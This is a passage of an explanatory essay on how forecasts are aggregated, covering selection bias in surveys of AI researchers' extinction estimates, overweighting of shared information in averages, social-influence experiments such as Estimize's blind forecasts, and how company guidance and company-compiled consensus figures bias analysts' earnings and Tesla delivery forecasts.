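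Other survey formats don't yield a probability of catastrophe. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent answered an open question by naming existential risk as their main concern. A researcher could name misinformation and still put the chance of extinction at 10 percent. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about self-improving AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. "Very plausible" might mean 20 percent to one respondent and 80 percent to another.

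A survey can also ask people to predict other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute initially presented one result from its expert panel as a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to a correction to its *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had forecast what share of the panel would say that the state of AI most closely matched a rapid-progress scenario. That share depends on who sits on the panel as well as on what happens to AI.

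### Employees who speak in public

Public statements by AI companies' employees are the most heavily selected evidence, because employees decide whether to speak and journalists or campaigners then decide whom to quote. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he posted this the day after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest.

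The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) credited the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gave the period as "this decade". The forecast actually came from one person and covered the years to 2036, apparently a much longer period.

Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, began releasing filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had filmed 22 people and released 12 of the interviews by late September. According to Palisade, as reported by the Czech technology site SMARTmania, it approached people through its contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

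Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high," according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The report gives no time horizon for Nanda's estimate, so his estimate isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's. An average of these figures would describe only the people Palisade happened to film. Prominent researchers' estimates range from Yann LeCun's effective zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99 percent, so an editor free to choose any twelve experts could produce almost any mean.

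These interviewees aren't necessarily exaggerating. Employees who fear for their jobs may keep quiet or moderate what they say, which would make public statements too reassuring. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports Coxon's claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. That claim also comes from someone who left in protest. The interviews do show that some people with inside experience hold these views.

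A petition counts more people but gives even less information about probabilities. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing did not involve giving a probability. An employee who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent might sign because she thinks even that is too high, while a colleague who puts it at 30 percent might refuse because he thinks the policy would fail or fears his employer's reaction.

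Suppose the letter reached 10,000 employees and 1,300 signed. If the signatories' estimates of the risk average 30 percent and the others' average 2 percent, the average for all 10,000 is 5.6 percent. With the same number of signatures, the average is 18.7 percent if the signatories average 10 percent and the others, who dislike this particular remedy, average 20 percent.

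## How one shared source of information enters every forecast

A panel without selection bias can still go wrong if all its members have seen the same piece of information, such as a company's sales target or an AI developer's internal test results. Averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error in this common signal. A simple average also gives the signal too much weight, even when each forecaster uses it correctly.

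### Why a simple average gives shared information too much weight

Suppose sixteen engineers forecast how many weeks a project will take. They have all read the project plan, which estimates 40 weeks. Each engineer also has a private signal, an estimate that none of her colleagues has seen, based on her own part of the work. The plan and the private estimates are equally reliable, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of ten weeks.

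The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Let h be the precision of the common signal and s the precision of each private signal. A forecaster with only these two sources minimises her expected squared error by weighting each source by its precision:

forecast = (h × common signal + s × private signal)/(h + s)

The common signal has weight h/(h + s) in every forecast, so it has the same weight in the average forecast. Someone who could see all n private signals would treat their average as a single signal of precision ns and give the common signal a weight of only h/(h + ns).

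With h = s and n = 16, the common signal gets a weight of one half in the simple average, as much as all sixteen private estimates together, but only one seventeenth in the best combination. If the private estimates average 52 weeks, the engineers' forecasts average 46, while the best combination of all the information is 51.3. Each engineer was still right to average the plan and a private estimate, because the two were equally good evidence.

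| Forecasters | Weight on plan, simple average | Weight on plan, best combination | Typical error, simple average (weeks) | Typical error, best combination (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 50% | 5.9% | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 50% | 1.0% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 | 0.3 |

In this model, the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is also h/(h + s), so the effective number of forecasts here never exceeds two.

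The engineers' average would be more accurate if none of them had read the plan, even though the plan is unbiased. Each engineer would then report her private estimate, and her typical error would rise from 7.1 to 10 weeks. But the typical error of the average would fall from 5.2 to 2.5 weeks, almost as low as that of the best combination. Comparing the two variances shows that withholding an unbiased common signal improves the average whenever n is greater than 2 + h/s, which here means more than three forecasters. This result assumes that the private errors are independent. If the engineers all learned to estimate from the same manager, their private estimates share an error too.

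Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, proved that the mean of analysts' earnings forecasts gives too much weight to common information. They also showed that adding a positive multiple of the latest change in the mean makes it more precise. In the engineers' example, they would all have forecast 40 weeks before looking at their own parts of the work, so their private information raised the mean by six weeks, to 46. That information should get more weight, and the right multiple of the change is (n − 1)h/(h + ns), or 15/17. This adds 5.3 weeks, giving the best combination of 51.3. In practice, nobody knows h and s exactly. If the mean had moved because management issued a new plan, pushing it further the same way would make it worse.

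Forecasts that rely less on public information seem to improve the accuracy of a real consensus more. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren (2024) sorted analysts' revised earnings forecasts into five types by how they appeared to weigh public information. Adding an "independent" forecast, which gave little weight to public signals, was associated with a gain in consensus accuracy four times as large as adding a "quant" forecast, which relied more on company fundamentals. For the median company, adding a forecast of a type not yet in the consensus was associated with a 44 percent larger gain than adding one of a type already there. These are associations, and companies that attract varied forecasts may differ in other ways.

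### When the shared source is slanted

Suppose the common signal is the organisation's own guidance, and the organisation has slanted it by b. If forecasters take it at face value, every forecast shifts by bh/(h + s), and so do the mean and the median. When h = s, this shift is b/2 however many people contribute, so if management has made the plan ten weeks too short, the engineers' mean forecast will be five weeks too low on average.

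Forecasters who expect the slant can subtract it. If they all expect a slant of a, the remaining bias is

(b − a)h/(h + s)

When forecasters judge the plan's slant correctly, the bias disappears, but the plan's random error still has too much weight. They can also overcorrect. If the plan has no slant but everyone assumes it is ten weeks too short, the consensus will be five weeks too long. When forecasters disagree about the slant, the bias in the consensus depends on their average estimate of it, so the most suspicious can offset the most trusting. But colleagues who have watched the same managers miss the same deadlines may all misjudge the slant in the same direction.

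A careful forecaster also gives guidance less weight when its slant is uncertain. If the slant has variance v, the precision of the guidance falls from h to 1/(1/h + v). Suppose the engineers think the slant could easily be ten weeks either way, an uncertainty as large as the plan's ordinary error. The plan's precision then halves, its weight falls from one half to one third, and a ten-week slant moves the consensus by 3.3 weeks instead of five. None of this helps with guidance that people don't recognise as guidance, such as the wording of a questionnaire.

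### Hiding other people's forecasts

Forecasters can also pick up errors by looking at one another's forecasts. On Estimize, an open website for earnings forecasts, users could see the current consensus and everyone's individual estimates before entering their own. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's activity logs to see who had looked. Individual forecasts tended to be more accurate when the user had looked first. But across 2,127 earnings announcements, the average of the forecasts made without looking was the more accurate one 59 percent of the time.

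People who choose to look may have less information of their own, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. They selected stocks at random, and when users opened the page for one of these stocks, the site randomly showed some users a version that hid all the Estimize forecasts for the current quarter. These "blind" users could still see the company's past earnings and the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the closest one in time from a user who could see the full page, and discarded pairs more than 24 hours apart. They kept the 103 announcements with at least fifteen pairs.

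Seeing the full page made individual forecasts more accurate by about 0.2 cents per share, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a one-tailed p-value below 0.0001 for this result, but a simple sign test on those counts gives about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence.

An identity explains how individuals can improve while their average gets worse:

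squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the forecasts

Suppose a company will earn $1.00 per share and two people forecast $0.94 and $1.04. Their average, $0.99, is one cent too low. After seeing each other's forecasts, they change them to $0.96 and $0.98. Both forecasts are now closer to the truth, but their average is three cents too low because their errors no longer offset each other. In the experiment, the forecasts of users with access to the full page had a standard deviation 11 percent lower than that of the blind forecasts.

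Da and Huang also compared blind forecasts with the same users' revisions. As soon as a blind user submitted a forecast, the site revealed the hidden page and let her change her answer. In a pilot covering thirteen stocks, the blind average was more accurate than the revised average on ten, less accurate on two and equally accurate on one. Most of the differences were tiny. The blind average's error was a total of 3.2 cents smaller on the ten stocks and larger by the same amount on the two where it was less accurate, so its total error was no smaller. Most of the increase on those two stocks came from the drug company Gilead.

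Estimize nevertheless found the results convincing enough to hide other users' forecasts from everyone at first, starting in November 2015. For the same stocks and the same quarters of the year, its consensus had beaten Wall Street's 57 percent of the time before the experiments and 64 percent of the time over the following year. For announcements with more than thirty forecasts, the improvement was smaller, from 62 to 67 percent, and could be due to chance. Other changes at the site or on Wall Street may also have contributed to the improvement.

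The experiment measured the effect of seeing other Estimize users' forecasts, but it could not measure the effect of the Wall Street consensus, which both groups saw. Any error in that consensus could still have affected every blind forecast.

### When exchanging estimates helps

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied imitation in a more controlled setting. They seated 144 students in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and asked them factual questions such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. The experimenters paid them only for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by agreeing with the others.

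Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread within a group of students without significantly reducing the group's error. When they sorted each group's twelve estimates, the truth lay about one place further from the middle in these groups than in the control groups, which saw no one else's estimates. The students who saw others' estimates also became more confident than those in the control groups.

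Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this and pointed out that it follows from the identity above. If the error of the average stays the same while the spread shrinks, the average individual error has to fall. He was concerned that an outside decision-maker may conclude that the truth lies well within the experts' range when it is at the edge, a danger he called "collective tunnel vision". Exchange can therefore improve participants' own estimates while misleading someone who has to judge the panel's reliability from its answers.

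The group's error fell slightly in Lorenz's experiment, for a reason that may not apply elsewhere. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean far above the truth. The mean of the first guesses for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. After seeing such a high mean, students who had guessed too low raised their guesses towards the truth.

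Exchanging estimates can also improve the average more systematically. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a network in which everyone had the same number of neighbours, a network built around a central person, or a control group. Participants in the networks first answered alone, then saw their neighbours' average and revised their answers. The average became more accurate in the networks with equal numbers of neighbours. *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017), by the same researchers, explains that this can happen when more accurate people give more weight to their own estimates, so the less accurate people change their answers most.

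In the engineers' example, the effect of influence depends on whom people follow. Their forecasts average 46 weeks. If everyone moves halfway to that average, it stays at 46 and the spread halves. If everyone moves halfway towards a senior colleague who says 42, the average falls to 44, further from the best combination. If the senior colleague had said 56, the average would have risen to 51 and the group's forecast would have improved. On Estimize, Da and Huang found that the users whose forecasts attracted the most views were no more accurate than others, but the final consensus tended to follow them.

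Individuals gain accuracy much more dependably than groups do. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed 2,236 trials from six experiments, where each trial was one group answering one question. The spread of estimates narrowed in 90 percent of the trials. Whenever it narrows, the average individual error changes more favourably than the group's error. The group improves only if accurate people have more influence than people whose opinions are close to the average, and even then it can overshoot the truth.

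The effect of social influence also depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few people overestimate wildly, as in the question about Swiss population density, the mean can be far too high. A group that defers to one member may then do better, because that member probably isn't one of those few. When the estimates were roughly normally distributed, equal influence produced smaller errors. Using the median also limits the effect of wild guesses, without requiring anyone to defer.

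People can keep some of their independence if they discuss questions in separate groups. In an experiment whose abstract is reproduced on the website Conversational Leadership, a live crowd of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions individually and then agreed on answers in small groups. The discussions improved the crowd's collective accuracy. A mistake that spreads through one group cannot reach the others, so the groups' errors can still offset one another.

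### Three causes of agreement

Agreement among sixteen employees is informative if it comes from independent evidence, but much less so if it comes from shared evidence, imitation or reluctance to contradict their employer.

Shared evidence can lead forecasters to agree even if they never speak to one another. Hiding colleagues' forecasts or making forecasts anonymous won't reduce this agreement, because each forecaster is honestly reporting what she concluded from the same document. An organiser could instead collect a first estimate from everyone before circulating the document.

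People who imitate may also be sincere. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who follow a popular choice because they think others know more from people who conform because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. Lorenz's students answered anonymously and could not talk to one another, so they had little reason to feel uncomfortable, yet their estimates converged. Collecting forecasts before anyone sees the others' answers prevents this kind of convergence.

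Rewards can strengthen or weaken the tendency to imitate. In the experiment in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), people conformed more when rewarded individually and gave more diverse answers when rewarded for the group's performance. But Estimize also rewards individuals, and its users put more weight on their own information than they should to minimise their own errors. Its points system favours bold forecasts that turn out to be right, and Da and Huang suggest that the users' overconfidence may help make the consensus more accurate.

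An employee who is reluctant to contradict her employer reports a forecast she doesn't believe. Blind collection doesn't prevent this, because she knows what management wants to hear without seeing her colleagues' answers. An outside body that guarantees anonymity could reduce the problem. Promising anonymity to a random half of the staff would measure the reluctance, if they believed the promise. The experiments on students and Estimize users can't show how large this effect is, because no participant had to contradict an employer.

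The three causes can also add up. Suppose each engineer reports a figure halfway between her honest forecast and management's plan. The average falls from 46 to 43 weeks, and the plan's weight in it rises from one half to three quarters. If the plan is ten weeks too short, the bias of the consensus rises from five weeks to seven and a half. Anonymity could bring the bias back to five weeks but no lower, because the engineers' honest forecasts still rely on the plan.

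## Company guidance and analysts' earnings forecasts

Brokerage analysts depend on the companies they cover for information and investment-banking business. According to *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004), managers who are annoyed with an analyst may ignore her at investor conferences and stop returning her calls. The paper quotes a 1998 *Business Week* article, which estimated that a bank earned 15 to 20 times as much per share from a new share issue as from the trading commissions that pay for research.

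Managers want to report earnings above the consensus because journalists and investors judge the results against it. The share price just after results also matters to managers personally. Many hold stock options, and by 1997 about 80 percent of companies had periods before results when insiders could not trade, so managers tend to sell soon after results are announced. Companies also tend to issue new shares in the weeks after results.

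These interests lead to a regular pattern that nobody has to agree to in advance. Analysts start with forecasts that are too high. Managers, who can follow sales and costs during the quarter, issue guidance below what they privately expect. Analysts lower their forecasts towards the guidance, and the company then reports slightly more than they forecast. The managers can sell shares at a good price, and the analysts stay on good terms with them.

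### A worked example

Suppose the consensus earnings forecast for the coming quarter is $1.10 per share. Managers privately expect $1.04, which turns out to be right, but they issue guidance of $1.00. *Analysts’ Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts* (Feng and McVay, 2010) found that the consensus typically moved about 83 percent of the way to the company's figure. In this example, it would fall by 8.3 cents, to about $1.02.

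| | No guidance | Candid guidance ($1.04) | Cautious guidance ($1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus just before results | $1.10 | $1.05 | $1.02 |
| Reported earnings | $1.04 | $1.04 | $1.04 |
| Reported earnings minus consensus | −6 cents | −1 cent | +2 cents |

Analysts don't move all the way to the guidance, so a manager who tells them exactly what she expects will still miss the consensus by a cent. Cautiously slanting the guidance down by four cents lowers the consensus by 3.3 cents.

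The cautious guidance also reduces the consensus error to two cents, from six cents without guidance, so guidance can make a forecast more accurate while biasing it.

If investors expect every company to guide low, they will take even a one-cent miss as a sign of serious trouble. A manager who would rather be candid then has a reason to guide low as well.

### The walk-down

The walk-down is the fall in analysts' forecasts from too high early in the period to slightly too low just before results. Richardson and colleagues measured it using individual forecasts in I/B/E/S from 1984 to 2001. They took the median forecast for each company in each 30-day block before its annual results, subtracted it from actual earnings and divided the difference by the share price. They did the same with two-week blocks before quarterly results.

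Richardson and colleagues found that forecasts started too high and then fell in all five periods they examined. Until 1991, the median forecast did not become too low before the results came out. In 1992–94 it became too low about two months before annual results, and from 1995 about three months before. The final median forecast was too low by only one cent, but one cent can turn a miss into a beat. Earlier research they cite found that share prices fell more after a miss than they rose after a beat of the same size.

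The change coincided with a new rule on insider trading. Before May 1991, insiders who bought shares by exercising options had to keep them for six months or hand over the profit. Afterwards they could usually exercise and sell on the same day. Companies were also paying executives more in options. Many other things changed in the 1990s, so the timing alone is weak evidence that managers' incentives caused the late pessimism.

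Differences between companies are more informative. The final forecast was too low in 54 percent of cases when insiders were not net sellers after the results, and in 66 percent when they were. But insiders might have sold because unexpected good news had raised the price, so Richardson and colleagues also looked for the pattern guidance should produce, in which forecasts switch from too high to too low before the results. The switch occurred in 21 percent of cases without net insider selling and 27 percent with it. This difference fits their explanation, but most companies whose insiders sold did not show the switch, and the researchers could not observe what managers had told analysts.

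Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki (2006), in *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets*, examined guidance that companies issued publicly between 1995 and 2001. Companies were more likely to issue guidance when analysts' initial forecasts were too high and, for a given level of optimism, when those forecasts were close together. About 60 percent of analysts revised their forecasts within five days of the guidance. Analysts' final forecasts were more likely to be ones the company could meet or beat if it had issued public guidance. This is direct evidence that analysts respond to guidance, but an honest manager would also try to correct a consensus that was too high.

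Analysts can keep the consensus low without help from managers by leaving good news out of their earnings forecasts. Washington University in St. Louis describes research in which analysts passed good news to clients through the text of their reports and their share-price targets, so people who saw only the earnings forecasts got a more pessimistic view. The analysts' own beliefs need not have been biased.

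### Why forecasts are too high early and too low late

An analyst who wants to please a company has reason to forecast high at first and low just before the results. A high forecast for earnings two years away supports the share price now, which helps if the company is about to sell shares, and the analyst can revise it many times before anyone compares it with the results. Her last forecast before the results is part of the benchmark the company has to beat, so managers usually want it to be low.

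She could avoid the contradiction by staying optimistic throughout, but the company would then keep missing its targets. She could also stay pessimistic throughout, but that would give investors less reason to buy the shares. Starting high and finishing low avoids both problems, provided investors pay little attention to the cuts in between. Research that Richardson and colleagues cite suggests investors behave roughly this way, because companies that beat a recently lowered forecast still received a higher valuation.

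Analysts' early optimism may have causes other than a wish to please. Analysts tend to stop covering companies they dislike, which removes some of the lowest forecasts, and they may also be too hopeful by nature. Richardson and colleagues leave the cause open, since their explanation only requires that something push forecasts down before results are announced.

Managers sometimes have reason to want a high final forecast. A company about to buy back its own shares benefits from a lower price, so its managers could gain by guiding analysts' forecasts up and then deliberately missing them. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) examine this incentive along with the more familiar incentive to guide forecasts down. Anyone correcting a consensus for guidance bias therefore needs to know what the company and its managers plan to do after the results.

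### Analysts with and without banking ties

If analysts follow guidance partly to win business, they should follow it more closely when a company has business to offer. Feng and McVay tested this with 4,985 cases of quarterly guidance from 1,708 companies between 1994 and 2005. They compared the median forecast in the month before the guidance with the median up to fifteen days after it, and noted whether the company announced a share offering within the next year.

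In the simplest comparison, the consensus moved about 94 percent of the way to the guidance when the guidance came before an offering, and 83 percent otherwise. Guidance before an offering might have been more reliable, so Feng and McVay adjusted for signs of its quality, such as the managers' past accuracy and the width of the range they gave. The gap then grew to 27 percentage points. That estimate relies on only 87 cases of guidance before an offering, because many companies lacked a record of past guidance.

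The extra weight was 33 percentage points for guidance issued in the six months before the offering was announced, and 4 points for guidance issued seven to twelve months before. The 4-point figure could easily be due to chance.

Feng and McVay estimate that the extra weight analysts gave the guidance raised their average forecast error by 40 percent, when the error should have fallen if the guidance had deserved that weight. On a $50 share, the increase would add about 2.4 cents to an average error of 6 cents.

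They also compared how different analysts responded to the same guidance before an offering. In 35 cases, analysts at investment banks or brokerages and analysts at independent research firms both forecast the company's earnings. The bank and brokerage analysts moved 24 percentage points further towards the guidance. Since both groups saw the same figure, the quality of the guidance cannot explain the difference. But the sample is small, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The test is also somewhat crude, because some of the brokerages did not arrange share offerings and so had no such business to win.

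In a larger test of 172 cases, analysts whose banks later helped to arrange the offering moved 34 points further towards the guidance than analysts whose banks did not, though the difference was again significant only at the 10 percent level. When no offering was coming, the two groups responded alike. Managers may have rewarded the analysts who followed their guidance most closely, or some banks may already have had the company's business and been trying to keep it. In either case, the analysts had a reason to please managers.

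Independent analysts also revised their forecasts in response to guidance, but by less. Independence may therefore reduce guidance bias without removing it, because an analyst with no banking ties can still believe a slanted figure.

Before an offering, analysts gave guidance 31 percentage points more weight when it was above the consensus and 33 points more when it was below. These estimates come from only 31 and 42 cases, respectively, but they suggest that analysts were following managers and not simply lowering the target.

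Two changes in regulation fit this account. In October 2000, US regulators banned companies from giving important information privately to selected analysts. The extra weight analysts gave to public guidance before offerings then grew, perhaps because managers had fewer other ways to steer forecasts. It shrank after a 2003 settlement over claims that investment banking had influenced research at ten large brokerages.

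### How much of the guidance is real information

A more favourable reading is that managers know more than analysts and share some of that knowledge through guidance. Feng and McVay's data support this. For each company, they scored guidance from the previous three years as 1 if it was closer to actual earnings than the consensus before it was issued, 0 if the two tied and −1 if it was further away. The average score was 0.55. If there were no ties, the guidance was closer about 77 percent of the time, so an analyst who ignored it would usually have done worse.

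Managers had a timing advantage because the median guidance came 28 days before the results, when the quarter was often over or nearly over. They can also influence the results through accounting choices, so some of their accuracy may come from making earnings match the guidance.

Feng and McVay also split each revision of the consensus into the part explained by an upcoming offering, the part explained by the quality of the guidance and similar factors, and the rest. The part explained by quality was associated with smaller errors, but only after adjusting for how hard the company's earnings were to forecast. The part explained by an upcoming offering was associated with larger errors with or without that adjustment. This suggests that guidance usually helps, but that analysts with a reason to please managers rely on it too much.

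Guiding down may also lower the share price as soon as the company issues the warning. Rees and Twedt (2010) argue in *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts* that this makes the net benefit of guiding down and then beating the forecast unclear. Some managers may therefore issue warnings to report bad news rather than to make the forecast easier to beat.

Companies beat the consensus far more often than they miss it. In the second quarter of 2025, 81 percent of S&P 500 companies beat their profit consensus, according to FactSet figures in Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance*. If analysts' information were unslanted, there would be about as many misses as beats. The imbalance is too large to be chance, but guidance may not be the only cause. Analysts can leave out good news on their own, and a company about to fall a cent short may be able to make up the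 difference through its accounting.

### What changes when a rival consensus exists

Most contributors to Estimize, the open forecasting website, have no reason to please managers, but they can read the same public guidance as brokerage analysts. If the guidance alone caused the analysts' late pessimism, these contributors' forecasts should be about as pessimistic as the analysts'.

In *Crowdsourced Forecasts and the Market Reaction to Earnings Announcement News*, Schafhäutle and Veenman (2024) compared the two consensus forecasts for 48,586 company-quarters from 2,668 companies between 2012 and 2020.

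| | Brokerage consensus | Estimize consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Company met or beat it on earnings | 74% | 62% |
| Company met or beat it on revenue | 61% | 53% |
| Median earnings minus forecast | 3 cents | 1 cent |
| Median age of forecasts at results | 68 days | 18 days |

A company's record of meeting forecasts can look different depending on the benchmark. Netflix met or beat the brokerage consensus in seven of eight quarters that Schafhäutle and Veenman show, but the Estimize consensus in only three. Among companies that matched the brokerage consensus or beat it by one cent, 53 percent fell short of the Estimize consensus.

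The walk-down was also much weaker on Estimize. Some of the Estimize forecasts were more recent, which could account for part of the difference, because old forecasts miss later good news. But when Schafhäutle and Veenman separated the brokerage analysts who post on Estimize from its other contributors, the analysts' forecasts showed nearly the same walk-down as the brokerage consensus, while the other contributors' forecasts showed only a weak one. So the pattern depended more on who made the forecast than on where it appeared.

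The less biased consensus also seems to have changed how investors reacted to results. Schafhäutle and Veenman examined this with a larger sample of 128,182 company-quarters from 2010 to 2020, which included companies before they joined Estimize and companies that never did. After a company joined, its average return over the day of its results and the next trading day was about half a percentage point lower than for companies not on the site.

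A lower return would be expected if investors had previously mistaken predictable beats for good news. Before joining, the companies most likely to beat forecasts, judging by their past records, returned 68 basis points more around their results than the companies least likely to. This gap suggests that investors had not fully anticipated the predictable beats. After joining, the gap was 16 basis points and no longer statistically significant.

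Companies did not join Estimize at random. Those that joined were larger than the others, and brokerage forecasts for them were more pessimistic. But returns for the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the drop was significant only for companies whose Estimize pages attracted unusually many visitors around results. Both findings make it more likely that the site itself had an effect.

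Brokerage analysts changed their forecasts too. In *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017) matched each company that joined Estimize in 2012 with one that had not joined but was similar in size, valuation and earlier forecast pessimism. From 2009–2011 to 2013–2015, the analysts' short-term pessimism fell by 63 percent for the companies that joined and hardly changed for the others. Forecasts for the companies that joined also became more accurate. Matching on earlier pessimism matters because unusually pessimistic forecasts might have returned towards normal anyway.

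In the worked example, a brokerage analyst who forecasts $1.02 is harder to challenge when all her competitors have the same incentives. If a public website shows $1.05, her clients can ask her to explain the difference. Pessimism fell most for companies that few analysts covered, and it did not fall where the Estimize forecasts were themselves the most biased. Analysts' long-range forecasts and stock recommendations did not become less optimistic. Estimize offers few long-range forecasts and no recommendations, so analysts faced little or no new competition there.

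The bias persisted after companies joined Estimize. In the larger and later sample, Schafhäutle and Veenman found that joining made companies only about 1.5 percentage points less likely to meet or beat the brokerage earnings consensus, a barely significant reduction. The reduction was larger for companies that joined in 2012 or 2013, so the 63 percent fall may not apply to companies that joined later.

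Managers responded by issuing downward guidance more often. After a company joined, the likelihood that it did so in a given quarter rose by 2.8 percentage points for earnings and 3.8 points for revenue. Upward guidance did not increase similarly. The extra guidance did not cancel the effect of the rival consensus, since companies still beat the brokerage forecasts somewhat less often than before and gained less when they did.

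## Consensus figures compiled by the company being forecast

A company that issues guidance influences outside analysts' forecasts, and it can also publish its own average of them, called a company-compiled consensus. Its investor-relations department, which deals with shareholders and analysts, collects the forecasts, decides which ones to count and calculates the mean or median.

The trade publication IR Magazine surveyed more than 650 investor-relations professionals about this practice. IR Impact's *To what extent do companies produce and publish internal consensus estimates?* reports that 79 percent of companies compiled their own consensus. Of those, 47 percent in Europe released the figure in some form, but only 9 percent in North America did. American lawyers discourage publication because it could look like an endorsement of the analysts. Managers can still use an unpublished figure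 by comparing it with their own sales data to see whether they are about to fall short of the consensus.

### Choices that change the average

According to IR Impact, companies include or exclude forecasts as they see fit. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Ten analysts forecast a carmaker's quarterly sales, in thousands of vehicles. Five made their forecasts this month (90, 94, 96, 98 and 102), three in the previous two months (100, 104 and 108), and two earlier (110 and 128).

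| Rule | Forecasts counted | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all forecasts | 10 | 103,000 |
| Median of all forecasts | 10 | 101,000 |
| Mean without the highest forecast | 9 | 100,200 |
| Mean of forecasts from the last three months | 8 | 99,000 |
| Mean of forecasts from this month | 5 | 96,000 |

If the carmaker sells 100,000 vehicles, it misses the consensus under the first three rules and beats it under the last two. It could defend any of the five, but a company that hasn't committed to a rule before seeing the forecasts can pick the one that gives it the target it prefers.

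Analysts usually forecast profit without one-off items, but accounting rules require companies to report profit with them included. Whoever compiles the consensus also has to decide which version to average and how to convert forecasts that use the other one.

Companies also ask for corrections to analysts' forecasts. In IR Impact's *Companies publish their own consensus estimates*, Dmitry Kushnir, investor-relations director at the mining company Agnico-Eagle, says he reviews the consensus several weeks before each quarter ends. If a forecast looks like an outlier, he checks it against the analyst's latest report and asks the data vendor to fix any mistake. This makes the consensus more accurate if he checks high and low forecasts equally. A company that checked only the high ones would lower the average even if every correction were right, because mistakes in the low forecasts would remain.

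Finally, the company chooses when to publish the consensus. A few days before a quarter ends, managers know most of the quarter's sales figures, which analysts haven't seen. Analysts may therefore treat the published average as a hint about the results, which would make it a form of guidance even though it is calculated entirely from their own forecasts.

### The case for letting the company do it

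National Grid, a British energy network company, began compiling its own earnings consensus in May 2011. It asked all 15 to 19 of its analysts to fill in the same template, so that everyone forecast the same quantity. It kept a record of how it had calculated the average and emailed the result twice a year to about 1,500 people, with a disclaimer that the figure was not the company's own view. John Dawson, its investor-relations director, said the company compiled its own consensus because of the number of errors in the figures already available.

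A company may also have the most complete set of forecasts. Bill Koefoed of Microsoft told IR Impact that four data vendors published slightly different averages for his company, while he had the estimates of all 36 firms that followed it. He did not favour publishing a company's own consensus, but he calculated averages for Microsoft's five divisions because the vendors did not offer them.

Kushnir objected that a company should focus on its operations, not on managing other people's views of its earnings. He also expected journalists to keep using the vendors' figures, so the company's version would have little influence.

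National Grid's template deals with inconsistent definitions, and an auditor could use the company's records to check which forecasters were left out. Neither removes any bias that company guidance introduces into the forecasts.

### Tesla's published averages

For years, Tesla had compiled analysts' forecasts and shared the average privately by email. In late December 2025, it posted the average on its website for the first time, as Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) does something unusual ahead of Q4 delivery results* (2025) reported. The table compares Tesla's averages for vehicle deliveries with those of two data vendors, Bloomberg and Visible Alpha. Where the press gave two figures for the same vendor, the table includes both.

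| Quarter | Tesla's average (analysts) | Bloomberg | Visible Alpha | Delivered | Delivered minus Tesla's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 422,850 (20) | 445,061 or 440,907 | – | 418,227 | −4,623 |
| Q1 2026 | 365,645 (23) | – | 368,903 or 362,000 | 358,023 | −7,622 |
| Q2 2026 | 406,024 (22) | 396,466 | 401,000 | 480,126 | +74,102 |
| Q3 2026 | 461,974 (24) | 463,761 | 456,896 | 486,532 | +24,558 |

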